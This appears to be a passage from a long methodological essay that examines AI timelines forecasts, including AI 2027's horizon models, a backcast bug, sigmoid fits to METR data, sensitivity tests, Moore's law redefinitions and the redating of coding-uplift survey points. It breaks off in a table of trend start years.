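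The intended formula interpolates only the extra speed that AI provides, so its result can never fall below 1. Halfway to the milestone, the code gave $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} = 3.06$, but the intended value was $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} = 1.87$.

| Progress toward the milestone | Speed in the published code | Intended speed |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (in the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
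| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both formulas match the stated inputs at the start and the end, so a checker who only compared those inputs with the code would have missed the error. The backcast made it obvious by producing a research speed below 1, which is impossible by definition.

titotal thought the equation itself was unjustified. The AI Futures Project said it was a coding mistake, and acknowledged that the write-up was too imprecise to prove what Lifland had meant. It did have some evidence, since the original code stored each speed-up with 1 already subtracted, which would be a strange choice for the formula that the code went on to use.

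The bug behind this error in the past half of the curve also accounted for nine months of the shift in Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. Together, the fixes and improvements also cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The project then checked the intended formula against history. Before looking at the new backcast, it collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research, and the corrected curve fell within the range of uncertainty. Collecting the estimates first was good practice, but the test was easy to pass. All six people were connected with the project, nobody had measured the speed-ups, and the curve only had to fall from 1.09 to about 1.

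### What the corrected fit is worth

The bug had also affected the comparison with METR's horizons. A doubling time of 4.5 months is too short for most of the years before 2024, but the bug hid this by slowing past research so much that the model's exponential branch came fairly close to the early systems. After the fix, the exponential branch missed the three earliest systems by more and fitted the systems from 2024 onward better. The superexponential branch, which had fitted poorly before, now fitted well.

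The AI Futures Project called this good fit largely luck, because it hadn't run the backcast before publishing the model. It also said that running the backcast would have revealed the bug. The fit still counts slightly in the model's favour, since the forecasters can't have tuned their settings to a backcast they hadn't seen. But they had seen METR's data when they chose the doubling time, so the backcast wasn't a held-out test.

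The project argues against relying heavily on backcasts. METR's record is a single noisy trend that combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and the very short tasks used for the earliest systems seem unlike the rest. The trend may also have changed. If horizons started doubling faster in 2024, a model with the correct current rate should backcast badly to 2020. titotal replies that 2025 has no special place in the history of AI, so a model that works should also give sensible results from an earlier start.

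The project is right that a bad backcast doesn't refute a forecaster who believes the trend has changed, but that forecaster needs to say when and why it changed, and to allow for it changing again. The project is at least consistent, because it also declines to treat the slight upward bend in METR's data as strong evidence for superexponential growth, and bases its case on conceptual arguments. But no change in the trend could explain the impossible research speeds, so the backcast should have been decisive in that case.

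The successor model starts its simulation in 2012, so every run covers years that have already happened. The project used backcasts to choose the model's structure and parameters, which should remove errors like this one. Because of this, a good match with history is no longer independent evidence for the model.

### Many curves through eleven points

titotal showed how little a good fit proves by fitting two curves to the same 11 METR measurements. Both had three adjustable parameters and both followed the data closely, with hardly any difference in fit. One was AI 2027's superexponential curve without the research speed-up. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and each later doubling 8.38% shorter, so it becomes infinite after $0.3855/0.0838 = 4.6$ years, before 2030. The other curve, which titotal called "quadexp", speeds up more gently and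 never becomes infinite. In 2030 it gives a horizon of a few months.

titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument that a forecaster could make for it. The table shows when each one reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Curve | Argument for it | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Recent growth is real and the earliest systems were too weak to count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
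| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-up | Jurkovic's median settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Fast exponential | Growth since 2024 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth is slowly accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The recent acceleration may be noise | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a 10-hour ceiling | Recent gains will run out | never | never |

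When titotal published these curves in June 2025, their arrival dates ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. Several fit only if you accept a reason for ignoring some of the points, and the fit depends heavily on where you choose to start the trend. Mid-2026 has now passed, but METR's tasks are too short to measure a horizon of 1.5 working months, so its chart can't directly show whether even the earliest predictions were right.

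titotal also objected that AI 2027's full horizon model has about nine parameters, far too many for 11 data points. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because Lifland and Jurkovic set most of the parameters by judgment. But every extra parameter gives a forecaster another way to move the future part of the curve while the past part still looks acceptable.

The data points also depend on a model. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get barely harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 minutes to 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of quick doublings between 2 and 30 minutes could reflect a fairly small gain in ability, and a forecaster who fits a bend to it may be extrapolating a property of the tasks.

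### The sigmoid dispute

A forecaster can also bend the curve downward too early. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading systems, the latest of which was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. METR had reported that sigmoid fits put the inflection, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already happened, on June 6, 2025.

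Only three of their 15 systems came out after that date. A sigmoid reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection, so the fitted curve allowed horizons only one more doubling. The data can't support so precise a ceiling. If $S$ is the sigmoid, $L$ its ceiling and $E$ the exponential that it follows early on, then

$$\frac{S}{E} = 1 - \frac{S}{L}$$

When a sigmoid reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential that matches its early growth. Even at the inflection point, it is below by only a factor of two, and METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends about that far on either side of the estimate. Data from several systems can distinguish the two curves better than data from one, but three systems are not many.

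The sigmoid had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues warned that the comparison was unfair, because they had fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, the measure used in the comparison, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the horizon's logarithm. Squared errors in minutes also give the newest systems nearly all the weight. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the total, while putting a 4-minute horizon at 8 minutes adds only 16. Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

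The same work became a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract is almost identical to the earlier one, apart from an added call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The title changed from a question to a flat denial, although the abstract still includes a disclaimer that the paper does not offer a rigorous forecast.

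Scott Alexander very probably criticised this work in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He doesn't name the paper, but he describes a Wharton team that fitted different curves to METR's graph in early 2026. Ge and Hamsa Bastani both work at Wharton, and their February 2026 preprint compares several curves on METR's data. The position paper and Alexander's example should therefore count as one sigmoid forecast. According to Alexander, the next AI system released after the analysis did not follow the predicted levelling-off. He compares the forecast with United Nations projections that kept predicting falling birth rates would flatten out, and solar power forecasts that kept predicting growth would stall.

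Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he has a stake in the argument. He also treats as a forecast what Ge and colleagues had presented as a plausible alternative. But they had also said that new data should decide between the models. A sigmoid with a low ceiling is easy to refute, because one system clearly above the ceiling is enough. That system would be little evidence against a sigmoid with a higher ceiling, and no run of good results can show that an exponential will last.

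Alexander proposes that anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. Under the distribution he uses, a trend that has lasted $T$ years ends within the next $t$ years with probability $t/(T+t)$. Counting seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019, he gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. If the trend is instead the faster growth since 2024, the formula gives about 50%. The result therefore depends on the start date, which the forecaster has to choose.

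Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which the next system's result doesn't refute. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that companies began training into their models in 2024. The inflection for basic abilities falls in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows roughly exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection. The leveling off follows from having a last inflection, and they acknowledge that the model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. A third sigmoid would postpone the plateau. Alexander describes airspeed records similarly, with propellers, turbojets and later engines each reaching a limit before a better technology took over. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI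 will get another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which can't be determined from either curve.

The second model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then diverges from it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, about two months before that divergence.

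## How much of the forecast date comes from numbers set by hand?

When several curves fit the past equally well, the forecast date depends on choices that the data don't determine. A checker can measure how much by changing the model and seeing how far the date moves. A removal test takes out or varies one hand-set number at a time, while a stress test changes the data drastically. If removing one judgment moves the date by years, or a wildly false measurement moves it by only a few months, the date comes mostly from judgment, however many measurements the write-up contains.

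### Months added directly

The clearest case is AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps model, which follows its horizon step with direct estimates of how long AI will take to close the remaining gaps to real work. In titotal's tally of the central estimates, the horizon step takes about 18 months, and the six gaps take 3, 6, 1.4, 1.7, 6.9 and 5.5 months, which add up to 24.5. The six direct estimates therefore make up 58% of the forecast wait after RE-Bench saturation, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

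Even 24.5 months is probably too low a total for the gaps. The forecasters entered each gap as a range with a long upper tail, and the median of a sum of such ranges is higher than the sum of their medians.

Offsets like these make the forecast less sensitive to new evidence. If horizons turned out to double twice as fast as expected, the 18 months would shrink to 9, but the total would fall only from 42.5 months to 33.5. That drop seems too small, because AI systems that learned longer tasks twice as fast would probably close some of the other gaps faster too. The forecasters calculated one gap, for the engineering complexity of larger projects, using a separate growth rate, with the horizon doubling every 3 months at that stage. By titotal's calculation, the doubling time in the model's superexponential branch would already have fallen to 1.2 months. The AI Futures Project replied that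 this criticism might be right. Its successor model replaces the separate gaps with a single optional one.

Removing the gaps altogether would not improve the forecast. The horizon step ends with an AI that can do software tasks about half a working month long when it has clear instructions and automatic tests, which is well short of a superhuman coder. The forecast needs some estimate of the time between the two, and zero months is probably a worse guess than 24.5. titotal objected that nobody can validate estimates about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The test measures how many months of the forecast readers have to take on trust.

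### A starting point that hardly matters

AI 2027's time-horizon-extension model has no such list of gaps and looks much more like an extrapolation. But in its superexponential branch, the data have surprisingly little influence on the date, because the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. To see why, let the first doubling take time $T$ and each later one a fraction $a$ less than the one before. An endless series of doublings then takes

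$$S = T + T(1-a) + T(1-a)^2 + \dots$$

Multiplying every term by $1-a$ gives the same series without its first term, so $S(1-a) = S - T$. Therefore $S = T/a$, or $4.5/0.1 = 45$ months. The current horizon and the target determine only how many doublings are required.

titotal rearranged the rule into a formula for the horizon at time $t$, which is equivalent to

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{a\,t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-a)}$$

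where $H_0$ is the starting horizon. At 10%, the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. titotal entered the year 2030, which comes after that point, and got a complex number. titotal accepted that the formula could still be a reasonable approximation over a short period.

The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's 10-year target when one input changes. It leaves out the offsets and the research speed-up.

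| Input changed | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None (15-minute start, 4.5-month doubling) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Start at 7.5 minutes | 78 months | 38 months |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |
| First doubling takes 5.5 months | 90 months | 45 months |

Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which the model's superexponential branch puts at the end of the series, where a doubling takes less than a month. A start of 15 nanoseconds is 60 billion times lower than the real one and adds about 36 doublings, but it delays the target by only eight months. Adding one month to the first doubling time delays the target by the same amount. The fraction $a$, which the forecasters chose by judgment, has an even larger effect. The wait is 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%. The original simulations fixed $a$ at 10% in every superexponential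 run, and Lifland added uncertainty around it in a later version.

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, ran the full model with the 15-nanosecond start, and titotal reported the result. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035, so the forecast did respond in part. Lifland had put 45% of his probability on the superexponential branch, where nearly all runs finish within several years whatever the starting horizon. The median therefore depends on when another 5 percentage points finish, which is roughly the fastest tenth of the other runs. A checker who looked only at the median would miss how little the early part of the forecast responds to the starting horizon.

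The AI Futures Project replied that the test lowered the starting horizon but should also have lengthened the starting doubling time, because in its view the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI systems are. With both changes, the whole curve shifts to the right, and the horizon is doubling every 4.5 months when it reaches 15 minutes, as before.

The project's rule handles the extreme case well. A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds implies a first doubling of about 16 years and an infinite horizon after about 163 years, which is at least a sensible result for such weak AI. With a starting horizon of 7.5 minutes, the first doubling takes 5 months, and the target arrives 5 months later instead of less than one month later.

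But the published program didn't apply the rule, so anyone who updated the starting horizon had to know to change the doubling time too. The rule can also conflict with the data. Suppose METR halved its estimate of the current horizon but still found a doubling time of 4.5 months. The rule would give 5 months, and the forecaster would have to override the measured doubling time or change the curve.

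titotal had also criticised the model for treating the 15-minute start as exact. The project thought that adding uncertainty there would make little difference. In the superexponential branch that is true, but only because the branch is so insensitive to the start. In the exponential branch, a twofold error moves the date by 4.5 months.

### A multiplier in the research speed-up

When titotal ran the benchmarks-and-gaps model with Lifland's settings but without the research speed-up, the median arrival date was four years later. The peak stayed in about the same place, which titotal suspected was because of the gaps.

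In the simpler model, the speed-up amounts to a multiplier on the whole wait. Only research on algorithms speeds up, and it supplies half of all progress, so if $s(f)$ is its speed after a fraction $f$ of the required progress, the overall speed is $(1+s)/2$. The ratio of the wait with the speed-up to the wait without it is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{2}{1+s(f)}\,df$$

With Lifland's settings, 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, the ratio is 0.52. It includes neither the horizon nor the doubling time, so it is the same for a 3-year wait as for a much longer one, apart from a slowdown that the code applies after 2029.

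The published results agree with this. Multiplying the waits of 37 and 73 months by 0.52, and allowing for the model's small offsets, gives about 21 and 40 months, or January 2027 and August 2028 when counted from April 2025. The AI Futures Project reports January 2027 and September 2028 for the two branches at their median settings. Without the speed-up, the same settings would have given about August 2028 and August 2031.

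Two hand-set numbers therefore cut the wait nearly in half. Fixing the coding error in the speed-up raises the ratio to 0.65. Including some speed-up is reasonable because AI tools help with research and will probably help more. But its size depends heavily on how fast research will go with an AI that nobody has built, and nobody can estimate that from data on past horizons.

### What moved the forecast by five years

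The AI Futures Model of December 2025 is harder to test by hand because it has 33 parameters, by METR's count. One of them, the doubling difficulty growth factor, corresponds to $1-a$ but applies to growth in effective compute instead of calendar time. A value of 0.9 means each doubling of the horizon needs 10% less growth in effective compute than the last. METR found that changing this factor alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

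When Kokotajlo removed this factor by setting the growth to a plain exponential, his date moved by only five years. The two results don't conflict, because the effect of a parameter depends on the values of the others. A forecaster who requires a longer time horizon needs more doublings to reach it, so a change in how quickly doublings get easier can shift the date more. METR thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to estimate this factor precisely, and that even rough estimates of coding uplift would narrow the range more.

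METR then ran a larger removal test by building a model without a time horizon. It has 8 parameters and gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. METR concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is useful evidence that the AI Futures Model's forecast doesn't depend entirely on one disputed curve. But METR's parameter values were educated guesses based partly on other timelines models, so the two forecasts aren't independent. They are also for different milestones.

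The AI Futures Project also published a breakdown of why its new model gives later dates than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project divided these five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Less research speed-up before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
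| Slower assumed growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came directly from new horizon measurements, which showed the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the old settings predicted. Nearly all the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions. The project disclosed this, and some of the changes were clear improvements. The old model had assumed, without its forecasters noticing, that research never gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Still, such a large shift with so little new data shows how much the previous date had depended on how the forecasters built the model.

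### The April 2026 revision

Three months later, the forecast moved back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project listed its reasons but didn't state how many months each one contributed.

Two of Kokotajlo's changes can be compared with simple arithmetic. He shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from 3 years to 1. Suppose that the current 80% horizon is 1.5 hours and a working year has 2,000 hours. With constant doubling, the wait is

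$$T\log_2\frac{H^*}{1.5}$$

where $H^*$ is the required horizon in hours. The old requirement of 6,000 hours takes 12.0 doublings, and the new one of 2,000 hours takes 10.4. The table gives the wait for all four combinations, and repeats the calculation with each doubling 8% shorter than the last.

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Constant doubling | Each doubling 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
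| 5.5 months | 3 years | 66 months | 43 months |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 57 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 48 months | 32 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 42 months | 29 months |

With constant doubling, the two changes together shorten the wait by 24 months. Lowering the required horizon accounts for 9 of those months if the checker makes that change first, but only 6 if the checker changes the doubling time first. The lower horizon removes 1.6 doublings either way, but each doubling takes 5.5 months under the old setting and 4 under the new one.

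Neither answer is more correct, because the wait is the product of two factors and some of the reduction exists only when both change. A forecaster who wanted the lower requirement to look unimportant could report 6 months, and a critic could report 9. Publishing all four results, or at least both orders, is better. Readers can calculate these results for the full model by entering their own parameters on its website. A different order could also change the size of each item in the five-year breakdown above.

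Kokotajlo's published median moved by only about 18 months, mostly because his model doesn't assume a constant doubling time. The 8% in the table comes from the project's median estimate of 0.92 for the growth factor. With that growth factor, the two changes shorten the wait by 14 months. The lower requirement accounts for only about three of those months because it removes the last doublings, which are the shortest.

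Waits of 43 and 29 months from early 2026 end in the second half of 2029 and the middle of 2028, close to the published medians. The match is partly luck, because the full model applies the 8% to effective compute, allows for AI speeding up research and for slower growth in computing power, and draws its parameters from ranges. The arithmetic also uses the same starting horizon throughout, so it misses any change to that horizon from newly measured AI systems.

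New measurements supported the change in doubling time. The trend was faster on METR's revised task suite, and newly tested systems, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The project's third reason was further analysis of existing data points. But the measurements didn't determine an exact figure. Kokotajlo chose 4 months and Lifland chose 4.5 based on the same trend. At 10.4 constant doublings, that half-month difference moves the date by about five months.

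The lower requirement had no comparable measurement behind it. Kokotajlo's stated reason was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This could be a sound argument if the system was more useful for real programming than its time horizon suggested, since full automation might then need a shorter horizon than he had thought. But if he was impressed because it could do longer tasks, the horizon data already included that, and lowering the requirement would count the same evidence twice. In the update, he doesn't distinguish between these possibilities or explain why he chose 1 year rather than 2 years or 6 months.

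Lifland's forecast moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's, although his doubling time fell by less and the update mentions no change to his required horizon. This suggests that faster measured growth alone can explain a shift of this size. It doesn't prove that faster growth explains Kokotajlo's shift, since their other settings differ.

### Running every combination

In the sensitivity analysis of its simpler model, METR varied one parameter while drawing the others at random from their ranges, instead of holding them at their central values. The result therefore didn't depend on a single set of background assumptions. Some parameters mattered less than expected. For example, the relative importance of labor and computing power had little effect on the date, because the model assumes that both grow quickly.

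Two other parameters mattered most. One controls how much harder it becomes to improve software as the software gets better. Even at a pessimistic 0.9, near the top of METR's range, the median date for 99% automation was 2034. The other is how much more efficient AI has to become to go from automating half of AI research to automating 73%. The date reached 2036 only when this took more than a 37-fold gain. METR's range went up to 67-fold, so its own assumptions allowed for that. The test changed one parameter at a time, so it is harder to tell from it what happens when both are high.

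A multiverse analysis runs every combination of reasonable analytic choices and reports all the results. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a finding holds under other defensible ways of preparing and analysing the same data. An ordinary timelines simulation also runs thousands of combinations, but it draws them from one forecaster's ranges and weights and merges them into one forecast. titotal's six curves are closer to a multiverse, but each curve changes several assumptions at once, so a reader can't tell how much any single assumption moved the date.

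AI 2027's simpler model is small enough to show how a fuller version would work. The table gives results for all 16 combinations of two doubling times, two required horizons, two growth curves, and the research speed-up on or off. The 7-month doubling time is METR's long-run trend, and the required horizons are Jurkovic's and Lifland's. Every result starts from the same 15-minute measurement and leaves out the small offsets. The speed-up uses the corrected ratio of 0.65.

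| Doubling time | Required horizon | Exponential | Exponential with speed-up | 10% shorter doublings | 10% shorter with speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months | 29 months | 19 months |
| 4.5 months | 10 years | 73 months | 48 months | 37 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 1.5 months | 70 months | 45 months | 46 months | 30 months |
| 7 months | 10 years | 114 months | 74 months | 57 months | 37 months |

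With April 2025 as the starting point, the forecast dates range from November 2026 to October 2034, even though they all use the same current horizon. The slower doubling time makes the wait 56% longer and the speed-up makes it 35% shorter, whatever the other choices are. But the effect of the required horizon depends on the growth curve, so forecasters who disagree about the requirement should first check whether they agree about the curve.

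With Lifland's doubling time and required horizon, and with the speed-up turned on, the wait is 24 or 48 months, depending only on the curve. He assigned 45% to each of the two curves and the remaining 10% to growth slower than exponential. These weights were also judgments, and they strongly influenced where his median fell between the two dates.

The 16 results aren't equally likely, so the share that falls before 2030 isn't a probability. The range also depends on which choices are listed. Adding a curve that levels off would add several results of "never", and leaving out the 7-month trend would remove the latest dates. A multiverse is most useful for seeing where a published forecast sits among the alternatives. If a forecaster picked the option that gives the earlier date every time, readers have reason to ask how the forecaster made those choices.

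After trying variations on the AI Futures Model, METR concluded that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. A full multiverse analysis could test this claim, but the result would depend on which models count as reasonable. A model in which growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 and no new method takes over gives later dates, but METR's exception for hitting a wall excludes it.

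## When data points or definitions are changed, is it a repair or an adjustment?

The tests so far mostly examine how forecasters use measurements, but forecasters can also change the measurements themselves. They can redate an observation, rescore it, leave it out (as AI 2027 did with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in its graph), or redefine the quantity that is supposed to be growing. Some of these changes fix mistakes and others make a stray point fit the trend, and the two can look identical on the finished chart.

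### What Moore's law was about

People have restated Moore's law many times. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled about every year since 1959. This count was for the chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. He based the observation on five plotted points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. He forecast about 65,000 components for 1975, the result of sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor.

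In 1975, Moore, by then at Intel, predicted that the count would soon double only every two years. In the version most people know, the period is 18 months, but Moore denied ever saying that. He traced it to a colleague who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds.

Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that the law had never been valid, and that it became popular partly because people could interpret it flexibly and choose the data that suited it. The rate changed, and so did the thing that was doubling:

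| Version | What doubles | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chips that are cheapest per component | 1 year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years |
| Popular, 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Popular, early 1990s | Processing power of a chip | 18 months |
| Popular, 1990s | Computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months |

These are different forecasts, and the industry could have met one while missing another.

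Moore's change to his rate was ordinary updating. He restated the rate openly, and he had worked out where the growth came from. Between 1959 and 1975 chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer dimensions had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together gave a 640-fold increase. He credited the remaining hundredfold to clever circuit design, which he thought designers had nearly exhausted. Without that contribution, growth would be 640-fold in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months, so his reason roughly determined the size of the change as well as its direction.

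The two-year rate also fit later chips well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of a little over 24 months. Doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.5 billion. The pace varied a lot, though. Tuomi found doubling times of about 22, 33 and 54 months in successive periods, followed by a burst of growth as Intel moved more memory onto the processor chip. The added memory took one Celeron processor from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months.

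Moore made two other changes in 1975 less openly. He switched from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones without announcing a new definition. He also relied on a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which he plotted at about 32,000 components and then counted as 64,000 in his calculations. The first doubling, from bits to components, may be defensible, since an ordinary memory chip of that size had about one transistor and one capacitor per bit. The second doubling has no such explanation, and it brought the count almost exactly to the 65,000 he had forecast.

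The recount hardly changed the trend. Growing from one component to 16,384 in 16 years means doubling every 14 months, and growing to 64,000 means doubling every 12. But the recount made a forecast that had missed by a factor of two to four look perfect.

Analysts have as much freedom in choosing dates as in choosing counts. Intel introduced an ordinary 16-kilobit memory chip around 1976, but shipments of such chips peaked only around 1983, which may be closer to when they were cheapest to make. Starting from the 1959 prototype, the doubling time is 15 months if the chip is dated to 1976 and 21 months if it is dated to 1983. Tuomi noted that most graphs of Moore's law don't specify which date they use.

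So restating a rate is fine, provided the old forecast is still scored separately. The two-year rule's good record after 1975 doesn't count in favor of yearly doubling, and neither version supports a claim about the price of computing.

### An observation moved onto the trend

A recent case involves a single date. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method for forecasting the automated coder based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the project tracks uplift minus one and assumes it grows exponentially.

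The growth rate came from surveys by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months.

The project didn't use that figure. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, so the project assigned it the later date when the long-run trend would have reached that level of capability. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that uplift grows more slowly.

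Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Wait from 2x to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys at their actual dates | 2 months | 8.5 months |
| Mythos Preview dated by the capability trend | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Kokotajlo's choice | 5 months | 21 months |

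The correction and the deference each add a little over six months. Together they account for more than half of the final wait.

There is a good case for the correction. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company's earlier models fit a line that rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sits 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress. Adding those five months to the seven between the surveys gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, close to the project's figure.

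The same calculation can be done without moving any date. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the line, the two models are about 13.7 points apart, so uplift minus one doubled with every 3.8 points of capability. A forecaster who expects capability to rise 13.6 points a year from now on gets a doubling time of 3.4 months. Using the uncorrected figure would mean assuming that a leap like Mythos Preview happens every seven months.

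The correction assumes that capability growth returns to its old rate. If growth has sped up permanently, the correction discards the evidence of it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with a break in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope of Anthropic's fit rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and that at the faster rate uplift minus one would double every 1.6 months.

Later evidence gives the correction some support. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line. But it is the weaker of the two models, so it can't show the trend among the best systems.

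Records of code output are also consistent with the correction, which assumes a leap followed by slower growth. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own view and not METR's, uses Anthropic's counts of merged code per contributor. Output was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If engineers spent a constant share of their time coding, their coding speed rose by the same factors. The gain in speed (the factor minus one) then doubled in under two months around the arrival of Mythos Preview, and afterwards grew at a rate of more than five months per doubling. Kwa warns that AI may write wordier code and that people now generate some code that is barely worth having.

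The published case doesn't show whether the project would apply its redating rule in both directions, because the project's note describes redating only Mythos Preview, with no matching step for Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model 2 points below the line had produced the same 4x. Applying the rule would move the model's date almost two months earlier, cut the interval between the surveys to about five months, and shorten the doubling time to 1.5 months. Forecasters who found a two-month doubling time implausibly fast would probably have hesitated to publish that.

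There was also a survey in between. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 16 Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 2.52x. Opus 4.6 was one of the models Anthropic used to fit the old line, so it should need little correction. Yet uplift minus one had risen from 0.25 to 1.52 in about five months, again doubling in just under two months. If the surveys are right, uplift was already growing that fast before Mythos Preview, so that model's unusual capability can't be the whole explanation.

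The surveys may well be wrong. The first figure is the median answer from thirty people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, the second is an average of 16 answers that ranged from 1.3x to 8x, and the third is a geometric mean across technical staff. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked about productivity, and the project used the answers as a measure of coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found it unclear what a 4x productivity gain was supposed to mean.

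The project argues that employees can exaggerate without distorting the growth rate if they exaggerate by the same amount each time. That is true if they always inflate uplift minus one by the same factor. Other errors don't cancel, and the estimated growth rate is especially sensitive to errors in the small starting value. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5x, the corrected doubling time is almost 5 months instead of 3.5.

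A broader survey also suggests slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, and they estimated 1.3x for March 2025, looking back, and 2x for March 2026. At that rate, the gain above 1x doubles about every seven months. The survey measures value, not coding speed, and METR has tentative reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about past gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied.

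A doubling time of five months is therefore reasonable, but the reason given for it, a colleague's sense that growth is slower, would equally support 4 months or 7. That range moves the forecast date by about a year. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold for an automated coder. The project's full model sets it at an uplift of 32x, but he used 20x, arguing that an AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks and still complete them. At 5 months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about three and a half months. The lower time-horizon requirement he had adopted in April also brought the date forward, by a larger amount.

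### Where a trend begins

A forecaster can choose which data points to fit without changing any of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported three doubling times for the same series, each calculated from a different starting year. The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in late November 2025 to a horizon of one working month.

| First year included | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
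|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | mid-2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
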